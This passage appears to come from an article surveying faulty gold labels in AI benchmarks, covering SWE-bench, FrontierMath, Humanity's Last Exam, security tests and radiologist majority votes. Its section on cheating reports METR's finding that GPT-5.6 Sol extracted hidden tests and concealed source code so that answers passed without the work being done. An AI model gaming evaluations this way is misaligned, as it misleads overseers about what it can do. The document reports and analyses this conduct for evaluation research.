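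To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier. Because GPT-5 could see the gold patch and might have revealed it, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate.

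*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports that each model it tested showed signs of having seen more than 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and could recall parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%. The lower figure is stronger evidence, because a model that knows a project well might guess which file needs changing without having seen the patch.

Remembering a problem doesn't always change the result, because the model might have solved it anyway. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the problems it judged to be contaminated, and the scores of the ten leading systems fell by up to 11.8%. On problems that would take a person between one and four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20% in relative terms, compared with less than 10% on shorter problems. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as problems get harder. That is plausible, though the removed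 problems may also have been easier than the rest for other reasons. Some developers now screen problems in a similar way. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic reported headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7, it left out problems that showed signs of memorisation.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set, instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, 286 of which an automatic filter flagged as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that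 about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

This figure is a share of the whole set, unlike the February one, but OpenAI closely examined only the flagged tasks, so it would have missed any flaws the filter didn't pick up. The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least about 75 broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. In the others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it.

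OpenAI conducted the audit itself and competes on the benchmarks it was judging, so it had an interest in explaining away its models' failures, although it also had to retract its own advice. Its doubts have some outside support. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, systems' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June. It also reports that OpenAI didn't name a replacement this time.

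### Would the maintainers merge it?

Adding more tests can't settle whether a patch is good enough to use. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked the people who normally decide. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and gave them 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI.

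Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

Those two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The baseline acceptance rate for human patches is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. But even if the true rate were as low as 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

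The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the fault or broke other code, which means the tests had passed a wrong answer. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. The gap therefore combines errors in the gold label with qualities the tests were never meant to measure. METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

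METR also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's 82 flawed problems came from a very different sample, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI examined the problems most likely to have unfair tests, while METR's 31 patches were left over from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample.

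A maintainer's decision to merge is a form of approval, and it can be wrong too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 AI-written patches that were meant to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine of them either brought no significant improvement on the main workload or made it slower. Running the program is better evidence of its speed than the maintainer's acceptance, but the maintainer is the better judge of whether other people can read and maintain the code.

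### When the model cheats

METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the SWE-bench tests, but about 8 minutes when the maintainers judged success. METR is more confident that the tests overstate the horizon than it is in these particular figures.

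METR (2026) found an even larger discrepancy in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. Its final answers could then pass even though it hadn't done the work the tasks were meant to measure.

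METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting runs with cheating as failures records that the model didn't complete the tasks as instructed, but it might have been able to do so honestly. Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it avoided and produces a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording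 of the instructions.

The recorded passes and failures could support an estimate of 11 hours or one more than twenty times as long, so METR had to look outside the test to assess how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It judged from the general trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes the highest estimate hard to believe. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

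## Answer keys in mathematics, science and security

A bug in a program can have many good repairs, but a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so its gold label is a single entry in an answer key that an expert writes in advance. Many questions in chemistry, biology and computer security also have answers that someone can derive or look up. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 still found wrong answers in the keys to well-known tests in all these fields, and the maker of one test had to correct or remove 42% of its problems.

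### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it with more than 60 mathematicians and with funding from OpenAI. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). A script compares the model's answer with the key. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for mistakes and ambiguities before Epoch used it.

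Epoch AI expected a few errors to remain in FrontierMath, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives 7% as the estimated error rate at release. By October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but it used 10% as a cautious figure for the error rate.

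In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. A month later, it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These changes affected 43% of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 38% of the 50 even harder problems in Tier 4.

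The errors can be in the problem, the answer or the grading script. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three cases from January 2026. In one, the grading script was at fault, and Epoch gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 after fixing it. In another, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch reran the stronger models on a corrected version, which only two of them solved. In the third, the statement of a public sample problem contained a mistake, and several models had correctly solved the problem as printed rather than the one its author intended.

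The errors that Epoch corrected in June seem to have been mostly small slips. In *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the blogger abvx lists lost minus signs, counts that were off by one, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. The post adds that GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of them. It cites no source for this, so it is weak evidence, but such slips would explain how so many errors survived expert review. A reviewer who can't spend days solving a problem from scratch will tend to follow the author's reasoning, which may be sound even when the final number is wrong.

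An AI reviewer is most likely to question a key when its own answer differs, so it can miss an error that it shares with the author, or one in a problem it can't solve. The 42% may therefore be too low.

### How far the scores moved

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting agency Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%. The Decoder gives the later score as about 75%.

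The correction could account for nearly all of that rise, but only on the most favourable assumptions. Epoch scores models on the problems it keeps private, which numbered 48 in the old Tier 4 and 41 in the new one. A score of 35.4% on the old set means 17 problems solved. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 7 problems that Epoch removed, dropping them would lift its score to 17 out of 41, or 41%. If it had also failed all 12 problems that Epoch corrected, and now solved every one, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. Some of the rise may be due to ordinary variation between runs or to different settings.

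The errors had also distorted a forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs by various models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It guessed that this share would level off below 70% with further attempts. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that the models of the time probably couldn't solve about 20% of the problems.

Epoch later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers, the same share that no model had solved. Many of the unsolved problems may have had wrong answer keys, but the two groups can't be identical, since some errors probably didn't affect the grading and some sound problems were surely too hard. By June 2026, according to Digital Applied, the best models scored about 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

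### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written by experts around the world to be hard for the best models. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

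The exam's makers later ran their own check and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a similar group of subjects, or 25% under a method closer to FutureHouse's. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, which has many mathematics questions. An answer that contradicts a published paper is also not necessarily wrong.

One likely cause, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, is that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos points to the makers' rule of keeping a question only if leading models failed it, since a model that gives the right answer will appear to fail if the key is wrong.

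An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of them correctly. The model will fail 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys, and it will appear to fail nearly all of the other 50 because even its right answers won't match the keys. If the exam keeps only the questions the model appears to fail, it will have about 240 questions, and roughly 21% of them will have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted. Any test that selects questions because models fail them will tend to accumulate wrong keys.

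In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question's statement, answer and author's worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which questions were sound. When a question seemed faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

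They approved 668 questions unchanged (27%), revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) as uncertain. The 46% includes questions revised for faults other than a wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues distinguish 19 kinds of fault, 10 of which concern the worked solution, which is not used to score models. Others include missing conditions in the question, incomplete answers and faulty notation.

The scores give a better idea of how many questions had faults that mattered. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version. On questions whose statement or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the entire gain came from those questions, they made up between 18% (7 ÷ 40) and 33% (10 ÷ 30) of all questions. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both gains refer to the same set of questions.

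Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They used AI models to look for errors and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they may accept an answer more readily after seeing several models agree on it. A fully independent check would have experts solve a sample of the revised questions without seeing the models' answers.

### Looking for wrong keys in security tests

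Many questions about computer security have answers in public catalogues. For example, the CVE list records known software vulnerabilities, and the CWE list classifies the weaknesses behind them. These catalogues change, so a correct answer key may go out of date.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security tests with 48,662 questions in all. They ran ten models and flagged 1,140 questions on which most of them disagreed with the answer key. An automated verifier then searched for evidence about 998 of these questions. It judged the key wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%), leaving 107 in neither group.

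Of the flags that were checked, 23.8% turned out to be real errors. This figure is the precision of the flags, not the error rate of the tests, because Berriche and colleagues checked only questions that had already been flagged. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limitation. The 238 wrong keys are 0.5% of all 48,662 questions.

That figure isn't the error rate either, because nobody checked the 47,522 questions without a flag. The method misses a wrong key whenever most of the models give the same wrong answer as the key. If 1% of the unflagged questions had wrong keys, there would be 475 more errors, about twice the 238 that the verifier found. Those 238 verdicts also came from software, not people.

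In each of the 653 false alarms, most of the models disagreed with a key that the verifier judged correct, so agreement among models is poor evidence that they are right. Models often make the same mistakes, probably because they learn from much of the same text.

Faulty grading software can also produce a badly wrong score, even with a correct key. One of the tests allowed GPT-5.4 only five tokens for its answer, fewer than the service would accept, so every request failed. The model scored 0.3% because the grader found stray matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Strict grading can reject a right answer about who carried out an attack, because the same hacking group can have several names, such as APT28 and FancyBear.

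### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and that a share *e* of the keys are wrong. A right answer earns credit only when the key is also right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the questions. A wrong answer earns credit only when the key is wrong as well and the two match. If the chance of a match is *q*, this adds (1 − a)eq. As long as the model's errors are independent of the errors in the key,

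measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and 10% of the key's answers are wrong. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 30% of the time. The model's measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.8565, more than nine points below its true accuracy. A perfect model would score 90% against the same key.

The chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key depends mainly on the type of question. With two options, it always does. With four, a model that picks a wrong option at random matches the key a third of the time. On FrontierMath, the chance is close to zero unless the model makes the same mistake as the author, so wrong keys almost always lower the score.

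The formula can also be written as eq + a(1 − e − eq), which is 0.03 + 0.87a in this example. A true 10-point difference between two models would therefore appear as 8.7 points, but the better model would still rank first. This fits the FrontierMath results, where the ranking stayed the same even though the scores changed a great deal.

The models' ranking can change if one model is more likely than another to repeat the wrong keys. A model might do this because the test leaked into its training data, or because it learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question. In the following example, 10 of 100 keys are wrong. Model A's errors are independent of the errors in the keys, as the formula assumes, while Model B repeats 40% of the wrong keys.

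| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right (90 questions) | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Right answers where the key is wrong (10 questions) | 9.5 | At most 6 |
| Answers that match a wrong key | 0.15 | 4 |
| Measured accuracy | 85.65% | 89.5% |
| True accuracy | 95% | At most 91.5% |

Model B scores almost four points higher, but its true accuracy is at least 3.5 points lower, so choosing between the two models by score would select the less accurate one. Training a model to match these keys would also reward it for repeating their errors.

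FrontierMath's answer keys could plausibly have leaked, because OpenAI has the solutions to most of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems available to OpenAI and those Epoch held back. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the available problems and 42% of the held-back ones. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the available problems and 55% of the held-back ones. The two differences are in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant. The rise in scores after the June correction is also reassuring, since a model that had memorised the wrong keys would have lost points when Epoch replaced them.

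A correct answer to a sound problem still doesn't show how the model reached it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, but it appears to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem may therefore have tested the model's ability to search the literature more than its ability to do new mathematics.

### Proofs that a computer can check

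Some mathematical tests don't need an answer key. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or results already proved. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if there is a gap. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and a model can't pass it by arguing persuasively for a false result.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, all from the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. There was no answer key because nobody knew the answers, so a model passes if it produces a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. Five AI systems each had a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

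An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translated it into Lean and left out "greater than 2", a model could disprove the Lean statement in a few lines, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The disproof would be valid but would have no bearing on the conjecture.

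Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. It took 50 of the 68 formal statements from an existing Google collection and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch says its staff aren't Lean experts and that "errors may exist". Someone who can read Lean and knows what the mathematician meant therefore still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem, though this takes far less work than checking a long proof.

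## Chest X-rays: when the gold label is a majority vote

A later scan or operation sometimes settles what was in a patient's chest, but evaluators often have only the X-ray, so they ask several radiologists to read it and use the majority's answer as the gold label. If the radiologists split three to two, that label has only one more vote than the alternative. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test with many such labels can make a weak model look as good as a doctor.

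Elangovan and colleagues used the test set of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Health Care. Five radiologists had independently read each of its 500 films and recorded whether it showed various findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed area of lung. Three other radiologists had read the films too. Elangovan and colleagues asked four general-purpose models (GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini) whether each patient had each condition, then scored the models and the three other radiologists against the majority vote of the original five. Those three had no part in setting the labels, so their scores measure how well an independent expert does on the same test.

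### The coin-toss model

Suppose a share *p* of radiologists would give the majority answer on a certain film. If three out of five gave it, the best estimate of *p* is 0.6. Elangovan and colleagues assume that another radiologist with similar training will side with the majority with probability *p*. Over many films of this kind, that radiologist's expected accuracy is *p*.

Luck changes the score little when there are many films. On 100 films with *p* at 0.6, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points. The chance of matching the majority on 80 or more films is about 0.00002, compared with 0.99 if *p* is 0.9. A radiologist whose *p* is 0.6 on one set of films and 0.9 on another could therefore score about 60% on the first and 90% on the second, with no change in skill.

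Someone who answers yes or no at random scores about 50% on both sets. The expert's lead over the guesser is 40 percentage points when *p* is 0.9 but only 10 when it is 0.6, and it disappears when the profession is evenly divided. Small tests make it even harder to tell the two apart. On ten films, a random guesser has a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, and a radiologist with *p* at 0.6 has a 17% chance.

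Accuracy is a poor measure for rare findings, because a model that always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time if only 5% of patients have the condition. Evaluators therefore often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases the reader finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of true positives, divided by that same figure plus the number of errors. If a share *m* of the films are positive by majority vote, a reader who follows the coin-toss model finds *mp* true positives per film and makes 1 − *p* errors per film, counting both missed findings and false alarms. So

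expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

With *p* at 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 when half the films are positive, 0.64 when one in ten is, and 0.15 when one in a hundred is. A low F1 can therefore mean that the reader is poor, that the experts disagree, or just that the finding is rare.

### Where the radiologists agreed and where they split

Elangovan and colleagues then grouped the films by how the five radiologists had voted, and scored each group separately. The clearest results are for support devices, such as pacemakers and breathing tubes.

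| Vote of the five | Films | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: GPT-5.1 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4–1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

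On the films where all five agreed, the models' F1 was 22 points below the radiologists'. The models were 72% accurate, so each was wrong on about 97 of the 345 films, compared with about 7 for the average radiologist. On the films with a 3–2 vote, the four models averaged an F1 of about 0.76 and the radiologists 0.72, so the models appear to have outperformed the radiologists.

That lead doesn't show any skill. By majority vote, 29 of the 50 split films were positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had a precision of 58%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.73, slightly above the radiologists' score. The radiologists were still ahead of both models in the table on accuracy, which doesn't reward "yes" answers in this way. With only 50 films, either difference could be due to luck.

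Across all the findings, the three radiologists' accuracy averaged 95% on unanimous films and 63% on split ones. The coin-toss model predicts 60% for the split films, which is close. It fits less well for a collapsed area of lung, where it predicts an F1 of 0.90 on the unanimous films but the radiologists scored 0.74.

### How an average hides a weak model

The overall score averages all the films, so it depends on how many of them the experts found easy to agree on. For support devices, the accuracy gap between the radiologists and Gemini 3 was 26 points on unanimous films, 13 on 4–1 films and 5 on split films. Most films were unanimous, and the overall gap was 21 points. If the test had instead contained 345 split films and 50 unanimous ones, the overall gap between the same model and the same radiologists would have been about 9 points. If the split films had also been scored by F1, some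 readers might have concluded that the model was close to expert level.

Elangovan and colleagues believe this has already happened. They cite earlier reports of expert-level performance on CheXpert, in which a model had an F1 of 0.60 across five findings and radiologists had 0.62. In their own data, Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists at recognising an enlarged heart (0.66 against 0.68), but on the unanimous films it scored 0.35 and they scored 0.70.

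The enlarged-heart result is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 6 of the 162 unanimous films were positive. Gemini's F1 and accuracy together imply that it found 4 of the 6 and raised about 13 false alarms. The radiologists made about three mistakes each in total. Gemini's roughly 12 extra mistakes are a real difference, but they come to 7 points of accuracy, the same gap as on the 4–1 films. The F1 gap is as large as 35 points mainly because so few films were positive.

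Sorting films by agreement also affects comparisons between models. On split films, Gemini 2.5 appeared better than its successor, Gemini 3, while on unanimous films Gemini 3 was clearly better. A developer choosing a model from the split films alone might have picked the older one.

Elangovan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in about 200,000 readings from a German breast-screening programme, where two doctors read each mammogram and a third opinion settled any disagreement. The AI's accuracy was 42 points below the doctors' where the first two had agreed and 25 points below where they hadn't. But the researchers had no independent doctor's reading, so they took the "human" answers from the same readings that set the labels. This guaranteed the doctors a score of 100% where they had agreed, so the result is much weaker support than CheXpert.

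Better evidence comes from dermatology. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024) tested a skin-condition model on cases from Stanford. A panel of three dermatologists labeled each case, and a separate Stanford dermatologist also diagnosed it for comparison with the model. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included the panel's leading one. On photographs from clinics, the model was 5 points behind the Stanford dermatologists overall. Where the panel was unanimous, the model scored 82% and the dermatologists over 90%. On photographs patients took themselves, the model scored only 72% on unanimous cases, while the dermatologists again scored over 90%.

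A test can also end up with mostly contested cases by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists, which requires knowing who gave which diagnosis. The public data didn't include this directly, and the researchers could reconstruct it for only 78 of 318 cases. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists than the 240 they left out. If the coin-toss model holds, this selection will make the models and the dermatologists look more alike than they would on ordinary cases.

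### When the majority is wrong

The coin-toss model treats the majority label as correct by definition. That is reasonable for measuring how far an AI model agrees with radiologists, but whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on the vote. A radiologist or AI model that is better than most radiologists at spotting faint tumours will often disagree with the majority and be marked wrong.

Even as a measure of professional opinion, five votes are a small sample. Suppose 80% of radiologists would see a finding on each of a set of films. A random panel of five would split 3–2 on about a quarter of the films, and the view of the other 20% would win on about 6%. Elangovan and colleagues partly allow for this by setting *p* at 0.97 instead of 1 for unanimous films.

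More votes don't help if the raters all make the same mistake. In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis* (Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues, 2024), four dermatologists judged images of 204 skin lesions, 91 of which also had a biopsy. All four diagnosed all 91 as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, but the biopsy contradicted them in 3 cases, or 3.3%. With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The study also can't show how often four dermatologists would all miss a cancer, since they had called every biopsied lesion cancerous.

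Experts do far worse on images that software also misclassifies. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network on a public collection of dermatoscopic images, which show the skin magnified and lit. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images. Chance alone would have produced about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly.

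Excluding images with no majority, the majority diagnosis matched the label for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the controls. The dermatologists reached a majority on 58 difficult images labelled melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. They diagnosed 31 as melanoma and 18 as ordinary moles. They got none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas right.

These results count against the majority only if the labels are better than the dermatologists' opinions. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for only 254 difficult images, and histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, confirmed 245 of those labels. The dermatologists saw only 190 images, so the 254 must come from the full group of 823. The number of reviewed images with a traceable biopsy is therefore unknown. Choosing images that every network got wrong will also have selected some with wrong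 labels, much as choosing questions that models failed did in Humanity's Last Exam.

The control images don't have that problem, since all the networks agreed with their labels, yet a third of the majority diagnoses were still wrong. Some of these errors would probably not occur in a clinic, where a dermatologist can touch the lesion and question the patient. The results are for majority diagnoses, so they don't show how often all six were wrong together. But they show that a majority of very experienced specialists can be an unreliable gold label when all they have is an image, and CheXpert's labels also come from images.

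### Other ways to combine opinions

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight and discards the count, so a finding that wins 3–2 is labeled the same way as one that wins 5–0. Adjudication can correct an oversight, but Elangovan and colleagues treat the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion and point out that a different adjudicator might have decided differently. A dataset that keeps only the final verdict therefore makes its labels look more certain than they are.

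The Dawid–Skene method gives more weight to more reliable raters without knowing in advance who they are. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater says "yes" when the provisional answer is "yes" and when it is "no", uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset and the raters err independently, one rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who all disagree with that rater and are each right 60% of the time. The one rater's vote multiplies the odds of that answer by 9, while the five votes together multiply the odds of the other answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

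Silva-Clavería and colleagues tried Dawid–Skene on the visual patterns that dermatologists use to recognise basal cell carcinoma, such as branching blood vessels. A biopsy can confirm the cancer but not whether a pattern is present in the image, so the dermatologists' opinions were the only evidence. On average, any two dermatologists listed exactly the same patterns for 128 of the 204 images, and one of the four often disagreed with the rest. Even so, Dawid–Skene made little difference with only four raters, giving the same labels as majority voting for 200 images.

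Relying on a single rater made a much bigger difference. When the researchers trained the same network once on one dermatologist's labels and once on the combined labels, the two versions found the same patterns in only 55.5% of the test images.

Dawid–Skene can't detect a shared error any better than a majority vote can. It weights raters by how closely they agree with the consensus it estimates, so a rater who is right when everyone else is wrong will get a low weight.

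In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) avoid choosing a single answer. More or better raters would make fewer mistakes, but neither they nor an adjudicator can recover information that isn't in a photograph.

Their data were dermatologists' rankings of possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. The usual procedure gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, and the diagnosis with the highest total became the gold label. In one case, three of six dermatologists ranked a haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first, and two did the same for melanoma, so a single label would hide how close the two diagnoses were.

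Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the dermatologists' rankings. The most probable diagnosis was haemangioma in some sets and melanoma in others. One AI model's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, so they contained the leading diagnosis in only 70% of the sets. Another model's suggestions included both and contained the leading diagnosis in every set. If the gold label had been haemangioma, the two models would have received the same mark, although only one had included melanoma, a cancer.

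At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty about the leading diagnosis. Measured accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on the set of probabilities used, and scoring against a single label usually overstated accuracy. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk made the labels more certain on average, but many cases still had support for more than one risk level. All these results depend on how much one trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues couldn't measure that, so they repeated their analysis with a range of trust levels.

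A simpler alternative is to score each film by the share of votes. If three of five radiologists see a finding, the film counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, rescored models this way on CheXpert and several other medical image datasets. The ranking often changed, sometimes including first place, and the new rankings were more stable when the researchers resampled the annotations.

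Elangovan and colleagues doubt that any such score solves the problem, because however one counts the votes, an expert can't stand out on films where other experts are almost evenly divided. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of films and the share of positives in each. This is more informative when there are enough films. But a developer who looked only at the unanimous group would ignore the hardest cases, where a better reader could help patients most.

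### Can a model be better than its raters?

Evaluators sometimes treat agreement between human raters as the highest score a model could meaningfully reach. *Handling Inter-Annotator Agreement for Automated Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2019), a paper on tracing the outlines of skin lesions, makes the related argument that annotation accuracy sets an upper limit on a model's real-world accuracy, and that a model scoring above this limit has merely learned the dataset's biases.

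A model can agree with the majority label more often than individual radiologists agree with each other. Suppose five radiologists each read 80% of films correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 68% of films, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. But the majority will be right on about 94%, because three or more of the five rarely misread the same film. A model that was always right would therefore score about 94% against the majority label, while a sixth radiologist as good as the others would score about 77%.

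A model trained on thousands of labels from different raters can come closer to the majority vote than the individual raters do, since it may learn what the labels have in common and ignore each person's slips. But the raters do limit the model when they share a mistake, because it will learn the mistake too, and the test will count it as correct.

The example also shows a limit of the coin-toss model. When these five radiologists split 3–2, the majority is right 80% of the time, so a perfect model would score 80% on the split films. Elangovan and colleagues' formula gives 60% for any reader, human or machine, but that figure is only right for a reader who errs as often as the raters do. A reader who errs less often can score higher.

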